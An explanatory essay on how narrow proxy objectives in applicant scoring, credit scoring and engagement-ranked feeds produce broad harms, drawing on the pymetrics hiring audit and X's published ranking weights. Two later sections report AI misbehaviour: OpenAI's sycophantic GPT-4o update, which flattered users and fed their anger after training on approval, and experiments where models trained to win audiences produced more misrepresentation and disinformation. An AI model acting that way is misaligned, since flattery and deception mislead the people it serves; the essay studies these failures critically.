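# How narrow AI objectives such as applicant scoring and engagement maximisation produce broad social risks at scale

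## What applicant scores, credit scores and ranked feeds are built to do

Applicant scoring, credit scoring and feed ranking all use statistics to make predictions about people. An applicant score estimates how well a job candidate fits a position. A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and a ranked feed orders posts and videos by how likely a user is to respond to them. Each system has a narrow objective, which is the single measurable quantity its builders want it to predict or increase. Organisations run these systems on millions of people, and critics hold that this has broad unintended effects on society, including exclusion from work and credit, angrier politics and harm to young users.

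### A job application

Suppose someone applies for a sales job at a large retailer. The retailer's website passes her application to an outside vendor of screening software, which asks her for more data. One such vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play a fixed set of short computer games. *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with researchers who obtained the company's records, describes a game in which the applicant pops balloons and the software treats her play as a measure of her tolerance for risk. According to the interview, the model uses only data from the games, not her name, gender, race or age.

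The software turns her play into a row of numbers, and the model turns that row into one predicted number. To build the model, the vendor needed examples with known answers, and each of those answers is called a training label. For pymetrics, the reference group was the employer's own current staff in the role, so the predicted number roughly measures how closely she resembles people who already have the job. The retailer wants a person who will sell well and stay. It cannot measure that before hiring anyone, so it uses resemblance as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what it actually wants.

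A threshold, or cut-off, then turns the number into a label. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a process in which the vendor marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" and sends that label to the employer, which makes the decision. The share of applicants who get through is the selection rate. An applicant who falls below the threshold but would have done the job well is a false rejection. Unless the score predicts performance perfectly, lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but also lets through more people who will do the job poorly.

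### A loan application

Lenders score loan applications in the same way, but with different data. The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments, for the applicant's file. A scoring model uses information from the file such as missed payments, balances, the age of the accounts and recent requests for credit. The model is trained on data from earlier borrowers, commonly labelled by whether each one fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following two years. It produces a score, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States, which the lender can translate into a probability of default.

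The threshold should be the probability of default at which the lender breaks even on average. Let *p* be the probability of default, *G* the lender's gain if the borrower repays and *L* its loss if the borrower defaults. The loan makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If a loan earns $1,000 when the borrower repays and costs $6,000 when the borrower defaults, the threshold is 1,000 / 7,000, or about 14%.

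If a hundred applicants each have a 20% chance of default, a lender that follows the formula refuses them all, although about eighty would have repaid. Most of the refusals are therefore false rejections, even though the prediction was accurate and the threshold worked as intended. Much of the harm in this field arises this way, from a gap between what the lender loses by a mistake and the harm a mistake does to the person refused, and it can occur without a faulty model or a prejudiced banker. In practice, the lender can also charge a higher interest rate instead of refusing, so the score often determines the price of a loan as well as whether it is approved.

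### A visit to a feed

When a user opens a social media app, the platform gathers candidate posts from friends, accounts the user follows and strangers. Models predict how likely the user is to click, watch, like, reply to or share each post. The system then combines those predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and shows the user the top of the list, a method called engagement ranking.

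A feed does not reject posts below a threshold the way a lender rejects applicants, but users see only a few posts at a time, so a post ranked four-hundredth is about as unlikely to be read as a deleted one. Feeds also get training labels faster. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a loan went bad, while a feed's users produce new labels within seconds, each time they tap on a post or scroll past it, and the platform can use them to adjust what it shows next.

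### Comparing groups: the four-fifths rule

A selection rate also gives a simple way to check whether a screening tool treats groups alike. The usual American yardstick comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, adopted with other agencies in 1978. Under the text in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example:

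- Group A: 200 people apply and 100 pass, a selection rate of 50%.
- Group B: 100 people apply and 35 pass, a rate of 35%, which is only 70% of group A's rate and so falls short of four-fifths.

The rule is rough, and its drafters allowed for exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Suppose that only 10 of 20 applicants in group A and 3 of 10 in group B had passed. The ratio would be 60%, which looks worse than before, but one more success in group B would bring it to 80%. An employer can also defend a procedure with a low ratio by showing that it is valid for the job, for instance that scores correlate with later performance. Under a "bottom line" provision, the agencies will not usually ask the employer to examine each component of the selection process for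 a job if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. This matters for software vendors because a vendor's score is normally one component among several.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability. This is legal responsibility for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed the guidelines from its regulations (OPM, 2026). NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) dates the change to July 31 and predicts only a limited effect on private employers. The commission has also put rescission on its agenda, which the National Law Review describes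 as a statement of intent that leaves existing law unchanged. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The 80% line remains a convenient measure regardless of its legal status, and researchers who audit hiring tools use it.

### What scale adds

Recruiters and loan officers relied on poor proxies long before they had scoring software. What changes when a model does the same work?

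The volume of applications gives employers an understandable reason to automate screening. Smith cites World Economic Forum figures of more than 3 million applications to Google in 2024 and 220.5 million to the Indian government between 2014 and 2022. At five minutes each, Google's applications would take 250,000 hours to read, or about a year's work for 125 people. The pressure to automate is rising, as Stanford HAI puts applications for entry-level jobs at nearly three times their 2022 level. At this volume, even a small error rate produces many mistakes; for example, a screening tool that wrongly rejects 1% of 3 million applications makes 30,000 wrongful rejections.

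By the World Economic Forum's estimate, over nine in ten employers filter or rank applicants with automated systems. Stanford HAI makes the stronger claim that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. The first claim is safer, because an automated filter can be a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a college degree, that involves no AI. In lending, FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, says that 90% of the top US lenders use its scores. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has told investors that more than three billion people use at least one of its apps on an average day.

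One model can also serve many organisations. A recruiter with an odd dislike of applicants who frequently change jobs rejects them at one employer, but a vendor's model with the same quirk may lead to their rejection at every client. In the records studied, pymetrics screened applicants for about 150 employers. Reliance by many decision-makers on the same algorithm, or on similar ones, is called algorithmic monoculture.

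An applicant rejected by one employer is likely to be rejected by others that use the same model. If four employers each reject half of their applicants and judge independently, someone who applies to all four has a one-in-sixteen chance, about 6%, of being rejected by all of them. If all four use the same model with the same threshold, and the applicant's data do not change, the chance is one in two. Each employer's selection rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice the difference from its own figures.

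A bank that changes its lending policy through branch staff needs time to retrain them, whereas a new threshold in software applies to the next applicant. A mistake in the software can therefore spread quickly, but engineers can spread a repair just as quickly if they learn of it.

The mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst Cathy O'Neil made an early and popular case for worrying about scale in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She called harmful models "weapons of math destruction", or WMDs, and identified them by their opacity, scale and damage. She wrote that "scale is what turns WMDs from local nuisances into tsunami forces". She accepted that a narrow model can work well, as a smoke alarm does by responding to a single variable, but she objected to applying similarly simple models to people when the organisations using them never find out that they are wrong. If Amazon recommended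 lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would fall and its engineers would correct the fault, whereas an employer that screens out good workers gets no such signal.

O'Neil's main example comes from a single school district, so it lacks scale. In 2011 the Washington, D.C., school district dismissed 206 teachers with low evaluation scores. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, but half of her evaluation rested on a statistical estimate of how much her pupils' test results had improved. O'Neil argues that a class of 25 or 30 is far too small for such an estimate. A few days later, a school in a wealthy Virginia district that did not dismiss teachers on the basis of pupils' scores hired Wysocki. If every district within reach had used the same score with the same cut-off, she might have had to leave teaching. O'Neil compares the teacher score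 with credit scores, which banks, landlords, employers and car dealers all use to judge the same person.

*Weapons of Math Destruction* is better at describing how a local nuisance becomes a larger force than at measuring how often it does. O'Neil chose her cases for their harm, and she included some systems that were not yet large, because they might grow. She also acknowledged that the risk scores judges use in sentencing had, by many measures, made sentences more consistent. Estimating how often local nuisances become larger forces requires data, most of which researchers gathered after 2016.

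*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) treats a decision point as a bottleneck, an idea taken from the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin. A bottleneck's severity depends on its pervasiveness, meaning the range of people and opportunities it affects, and its strictness, meaning whether it works as an absolute bar, a strong preference or a weak one. The paper's extreme case is an imaginary society in which one contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors get everything worth having. Even if the contest were perfectly fair, the losers would have a complaint, because there is no other way to succeed. On this account, a screening score can be widespread without being severe if recruiters only glance at it, but it is more severe if it removes applicants before any recruiter looks. Bottlenecks also form chains, in which the result of one decision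 becomes an input to the next.

### Who bears the cost

Refused borrowers and rejected applicants are harmed directly. Other harms fall on people outside the transaction, and economists call these externalities. When Washington dismissed Wysocki, the pupils at her old school lost a teacher they had reason to want, though they had no part in the scoring. If engagement ranking makes political argument more hostile, it also affects people who have never opened the app.

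The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm affect the operator differently, if at all. Users who dislike a feed can leave, and the platform will see the loss in its figures. In applicant scoring, the vendor's customer is the employer, not the rejected applicant. An externality, by definition, does not appear in either party's accounts. O'Neil makes the related point that businesses come to treat profit as a proxy for truth, because growing revenue seems to prove that a model works.

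A narrow task can lead to broad effects in five ways. First, the target may be wrong, so a system improves its proxy while what people wanted stays the same or declines. Second, organisations that share a model also share its errors, so a person it misjudges faces the same error repeatedly. Third, decisions affect later data, since a refused borrower builds no repayment record and a post that nobody sees collects no clicks. Fourth, organisations reuse scores for other purposes, as when employers consult credit records to choose staff. Fifth, people adapt to whatever measure affects them. In Washington, where teachers could lose their jobs or earn bonuses of up to $8,000 based on test results, newspapers found suspiciously high numbers of erasures on the answer sheets of 41 schools.

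## How the measured target departs from what was wanted

A proxy never exactly matches what an organisation wants. An employer looking for reliable staff might measure how long each applicant stayed in earlier jobs. Reliability affects that length of time, but so do illness, redundancy and a partner's move to another city. An employer that picks the applicants with the longest tenure therefore selects for luck as well as reliability.

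In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This often happens because people change their behaviour to suit the measure, but a measure can fail even if nobody reacts to it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who classified the law's variants in 2018, call this the regressional form. Selecting for a high score on the measure also selects for whatever makes the measure differ from the goal.

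### What selection brings with it

Suppose an employer gives applicants a test with score *P*, and each applicant has a true value *V* to the employer, which nobody can observe in advance. Let both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.3. If the two are jointly normal, an applicant who scores *p* has an expected true value of 0.3 × *p*. The same factor applies to the average of any group that the employer chooses by score:

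mean of *V* among those chosen = 0.3 × mean of *P* among those chosen

The mean score of the top fraction *q* is φ(*c*) / *q*, where *c* is the cut-off with a fraction *q* of scores above it and φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve there. For the top 10%, *c* is 1.28 and φ(*c*) is 0.1755, which gives a mean score of about 1.75.

If a harmful trait *H*, such as a readiness to mislead customers, also has a correlation of 0.3 with the test score, then its formula is the same as the one for *V*.

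| Share chosen | Mean proxy | Mean true value | Mean harmful trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The test helps, since the top tenth by score have a mean true value of 0.53 and a group chosen by lottery would have a mean of 0. But about 29% of the people in that top tenth are worse than the average applicant. An employer who looked only at test scores would overestimate the gain more than threefold, and the gap between score and true value widens as selection becomes stricter.

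The harmful trait rises exactly as much as the true value, although nobody intended to select for it. The calculation does not use the correlation between *H* and *V*, so selection on the test would raise both even if they were unrelated or strongly opposed in the population as a whole. The share of applicants with extreme values of *H* rises faster than the average suggests. About 2.3% of all applicants are more than two standard deviations above the mean on *H*, but in the top 1% by test score the share is about 10%.

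Whether the employer should use the test then depends on how harmful *H* is. If one standard deviation of *H* does more harm than one standard deviation of *V* does good, every tightening of the cut-off makes the overall result worse while the average test score keeps rising. An employer that measured *H* could subtract it from the score, but it would first have to know that *H* existed. In real data, a correlation estimated on ordinary applicants also may not hold among the highest scorers, the group that a strict cut-off selects.

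### Resemblance and default

Pymetrics scored job applicants on their resemblance to a client's current staff, which can be quite different from job performance. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the company used game data from at least 50 of each client's current employees in the role as positive examples, and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The cut-off score for "recommend" was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

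The negative examples were strangers rather than people who had done the job badly, so the model learned whatever distinguished current staff from strangers. This could include traits that had helped staff get hired, or had kept them from leaving, without making them any better at the work. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples, and a careful employer could choose its best performers. Bommasani and colleagues note that earlier critics had questioned the assumption that the game data predict performance, but did not test it themselves.

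On average, pymetrics recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position, which is mild selection. If the correlations in the example held here, choosing the top 58% would raise the average true value and the average harmful trait among those chosen by only about 0.20 standard deviations each.

In credit the target is closer to what the organisation wants, because a lender does lose money when a borrower defaults. The usual label is whether the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years. By that measure, a borrower who falls behind but later repays everything with late fees counts as a failure, and one who defaults in the thirtieth month counts as a success. The label also does not record whether the loan helped the borrower, so someone who skips meals to keep up the payments looks the same in the data as someone who repays easily. If selecting for repayment also favours people who cut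 back on essentials before missing a payment, the lender will not learn this from its default rate.

### The weighted sum behind a feed

A feed has no single outcome like default to predict, so its designers build a target by adding up many. The system multiplies the predicted probability *p* of each action by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The social network X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that the model makes about sixty predictions for every post. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists the main weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights: −31.2 for blocking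 the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting the post.

The table applies four of these weights to two invented posts. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people like but few discuss, and Post B is a provocation that draws replies.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
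| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.115 | | 0.263 |

Post B scores more than twice as high as post A, although users are less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. The probability of a report would have to reach about 1 in 1,200 before post B fell behind. The formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight, so if anger produces replies, the ranking selects for anger, just as the employer's test selected for *H*.

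X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. After the release, many readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

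X uses the negative weights to try to measure and subtract harm, as the employer could with a known harmful trait. After the sum, X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, marks down repeated posts by one author, and reshuffles the top of the list for variety. Each of these corrections addresses a fault that somebody noticed. None of the terms listed in the two descriptions measures whether a post is true or how it affects people who never see it.

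No natural standard sets how many likes a reply is worth, and X has changed its own weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in Twitter's 2023 release a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. In the 2026 weights, a like is still worth half a repost, but a reply is worth only five reposts. A bonus raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that platforms use experiments to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back. If X sets its weights this way, likes and replies stand in for retention, and retention stands in for whatever users get out of the site. The second substitution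 is doubtful too, since the same researchers found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them.

Selection in a feed is also much stricter than in the hiring example. X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, so a user sees roughly the top 1 or 2%.

Outsiders can now check the sum but not the probabilities that go into it. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X held back. The main gap is the ranking model's trained parameters, the numbers it uses to turn a user's history into predictions. X published the model's design and training code, but researchers cannot use those alone to find out which posts the live system predicts people will reply to. X also withheld the advertising auction, the method for building a user's action history and several of the cut-offs for harmful content. The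 weights in the sum may already be out of date, because Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two further changes to the ranking in October 2026, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

### Training a chatbot on approval

A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, but when a company trains a language model on approval, that proxy affects what the model writes.

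OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

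OpenAI explained the cause a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

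OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it launched the update. It tried the new model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a trial measures approval, so it is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please users too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

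This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no figures. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is also unclear from the assessment how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. But OpenAI had reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation, and the one it gave closely fits the correlation example. In that account, approval was the proxy, helpfulness was the true value, and agreeableness was the trait that came along with approval.

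### Competing for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the same idea under controlled conditions. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about how competition can push everyone towards results nobody wants. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

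In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They measured success by how often a simulated audience preferred the trained model's messages to the untrained model's, so 50% would be a tie. To measure harm, they had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for faults such as false claims about a product.

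The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
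| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In one post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, but the figure in the source article was "at least 78".

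The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. That would matter a great deal on a platform with millions of posts, though most of Qwen's posts were still not disinformation. The paper's abstract also pairs some figures misleadingly. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs, and the "sales" are wins in a simulated contest.

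Two of the results fit the theory badly. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so attention and falsehood do not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful even though they gained hardly any customers. This suggests that some of the harm may come from the extra training itself, which could make a model less faithful to its source text whatever the audience prefers. The main comparison, between models with and without this training, cannot separate that effect from the effect of audience preferences.

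El and Zou checked part of the simulation against real people. Human participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), a result very unlikely to occur by chance. This supports the claim that training on simulated customers can teach a model to persuade real ones. The check covered only the sales task, so it doesn't show whether real voters or readers would reward falsehood in the same way. The experiments are best read as showing that an ordinary commercial objective can make a model less honest, though the size of the effect in real markets is still unknown.

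### The case for using proxies anyway

Despite these problems, an organisation would not necessarily do better without a proxy. Someone has to choose among 2,000 applicants or 3,000 posts, and a recruiter who relies on instinct is also using proxies, though unwritten ones, such as an accent, a handshake or the name of a university.

Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, usually by giving the same information to a formula and to an expert. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only a small minority. In a 2013 review of hiring and admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that combining the information by formula predicted job performance more than 50% better than combining it by judgement. In the earlier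 example, such a difference would mean that the top tenth by test score average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, while the top tenth by an interviewer's ratings average 0.35 if those ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with true value.

This is a strong argument for formulas whose designers have checked them against the outcome that matters. It is much weaker for a model that scores applicants by their resemblance to current staff, unless somebody has shown that resemblance predicts good work. The studies also compare only accuracy on the chosen outcome. They do not measure which other traits were selected along with it, which is the main worry about engagement ranking.

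A written-down proxy can at least be inspected and changed. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun pymetrics' models on the same applicants to see what result each would have got from jobs they never applied for, which no one could do with human recruiters. X's critics can argue about whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like because the company published both weights. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a firm whose managers had spent years promoting flatterers would take much longer to recover.

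OpenAI still regards the thumbs data as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer. But training a model to collect as many thumbs-up as possible is far more likely to weaken the link between approval and quality than looking into the answers people disliked.

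## One hiring vendor, many employers: repeated rejection and group disparities

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one employer at a time or sent invented résumés to many, so they could not see whether a real person who failed one employer's software screen also failed another's. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not block its findings.

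### From games to a recommendation

Pymetrics built 16 games to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Each applicant played 12 or 16 of them, and 12 were the same for every position. Pymetrics stored the numbers describing an applicant's play, called features, for 330 days and reused them if she applied for a position at another of its clients in that time. If she was distracted when she played, her results could therefore count against her at several employers.

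Each model scored applicants on how much they resembled a client's current staff rather than random people in the pymetrics database. With the cut-off at 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.02 both led to "do not recommend". Some clients preferred finer bands, such as red, yellow and green, but the researchers used the two-way split that pymetrics uses in its publications.

On average, 41.8% of applications received a "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read those the software did not recommend. That is a reasonable assumption at this scale, but the records do not show whom the employers interviewed or hired.

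### Why the totals looked fair

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 90%, well above the four-fifths (80%) threshold. An average across positions gives 84%, which also passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar aggregate figures and found no adverse impact.

American guidelines, however, apply the four-fifths rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags.

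| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

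The shortfall is the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if its applicants to those positions had been recommended at the top group's rate. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so their shortfall of 11,513 is an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the gap in the affected positions was about 25 points. Both gaps are far larger than the five or six points in the totals.

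Sarah Bana, one of the paper's authors, explained the difference to Smith with an imaginary model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The counts in the table suggest that this kind of cancelling mattered less than dilution by positions with no gap, because positions with adverse impact against White applicants were rare. For example, if a quarter of a group's applications face a gap of 29 percentage points and the rest face none, the overall gap is about 7 points. If the highest selection rate for any group were 58%, this group's rate would be 88% of that, and the vendor would pass.

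Adverse impact also varied by occupation. After the correction, 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. Gender gaps were much rarer, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants. More than half of the 1,746 positions remain unexamined. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete data would reveal more affected positions and applicants. The percentage could rise or fall, since people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. The results also do not show that any employer broke the law, since the tests may have been valid for the job and American law may not have covered every position. Only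 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country.

### How race can matter without being an input

A model that has no data on applicants' race can still treat racial groups differently if it relies on other information that correlates with race. Researchers call this proxy discrimination.

Training a model on current staff can easily produce group disparities. Suppose that 80% of an employer's staff belong to group A, while the vendor's database is half group A and half group B. Suppose also that 60% of group A and 40% of group B play a game cautiously, and that caution has no bearing on the job. Then 56% of the staff will be cautious players, against 50% of the database, because more of the staff belong to group A. A model trained to distinguish the staff from people in the database will give cautious players higher scores, and applicants from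 group A will benefit more often.

Bana similarly guesses that the games pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups, and she suspects that the clients' workforces were not very diverse. A friend pointed out to her that someone at the poverty line sees risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. As she also told Smith, the study has no causal evidence on this. It has no data on who worked for the clients either.

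In a 2023 white paper, pymetrics stated that it removed bias from each of its algorithms to comply with federal rules. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about an outside review of the company, pymetrics tested each candidate model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until a version passed. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported on that review, which pymetrics funded and four of its employees co-wrote. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the reviewers inspected seven models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

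Models that had passed such a test may have later failed it because the people in the test data differed from the people who applied. Another possible reason is that retraining until a model passes favours models that pass partly by luck, which does not carry over to new applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so the cause cannot be determined from the records. The records do show that a check before launch does not remove the need to check each position again once real applicants arrive.

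### Rejection at every position

Group comparisons can miss another harm, systemic rejection, in which the same person is rejected everywhere they apply. Some systemic rejection will happen by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline for how much to expect if the decisions were unrelated.

Let *s*ⱼ be the selection rate at position *j*, so that 1 − *s*ⱼ is its rejection rate. If an applicant applies to *k* positions and the decisions are independent, then:

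P(no recommendations) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

This formula comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in independent trials whose probabilities differ. The researchers calculated it for the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results over everyone who had made *k* applications. The baseline is how often all *k* applications would be rejected if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied to each position.

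If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none.

That comparison is only an illustration, and it exaggerates the difference. Suppose half of all applicants choose four positions that each reject 20%, and the other half choose four that each reject 64%. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but about 8% of applicants will be rejected all four times, even though no decision influences another. The paper's baseline accounts for this by using each position's own rejection rate. The observed rate of systemic rejection was still significantly higher than the baseline, whatever the number of applications.

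The most quoted result is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable, since 35,712 people made that many and roughly 3,600 of them were rejected from all four. But 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position in the four years, so most applicants could not have been rejected repeatedly by this vendor.

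Some of the repeated rejections occurred because the same model scored an applicant twice. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, linking 142 pairs of employers. Few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so this explains little of the repeated rejection. Sharing within a company may explain more. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and the paper counts rejections by position, so some people may have been rejected repeatedly because they applied to several jobs that used the same model at one employer.

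Some repeated rejections may also be correct, since someone who would do badly in every job should be rejected more often than the baseline predicts. The records contain no measure of how well anyone would have worked. Research on other kinds of software avoids this problem by using tasks with known answers. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an earlier study, by several of the same researchers, of nine commercial systems for text, speech and images. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same cases more often than independence would predict. When one system improved, the gains went mainly to people whom the other systems already handled correctly. These findings make shared error in hiring plausible, but they do not show how much of the 10% was error.

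### The comparison with 108 large employers

To find out whether hiring normally produces this pattern, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). For that study, Kline and his co-authors sent more than 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and recorded which ones drew a call, email or text within 30 days. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants, so failure was more common than at pymetrics, but the share of applicants who failed everywhere they applied was close to the baseline. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3%; among those with ten, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Over the whole dataset, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

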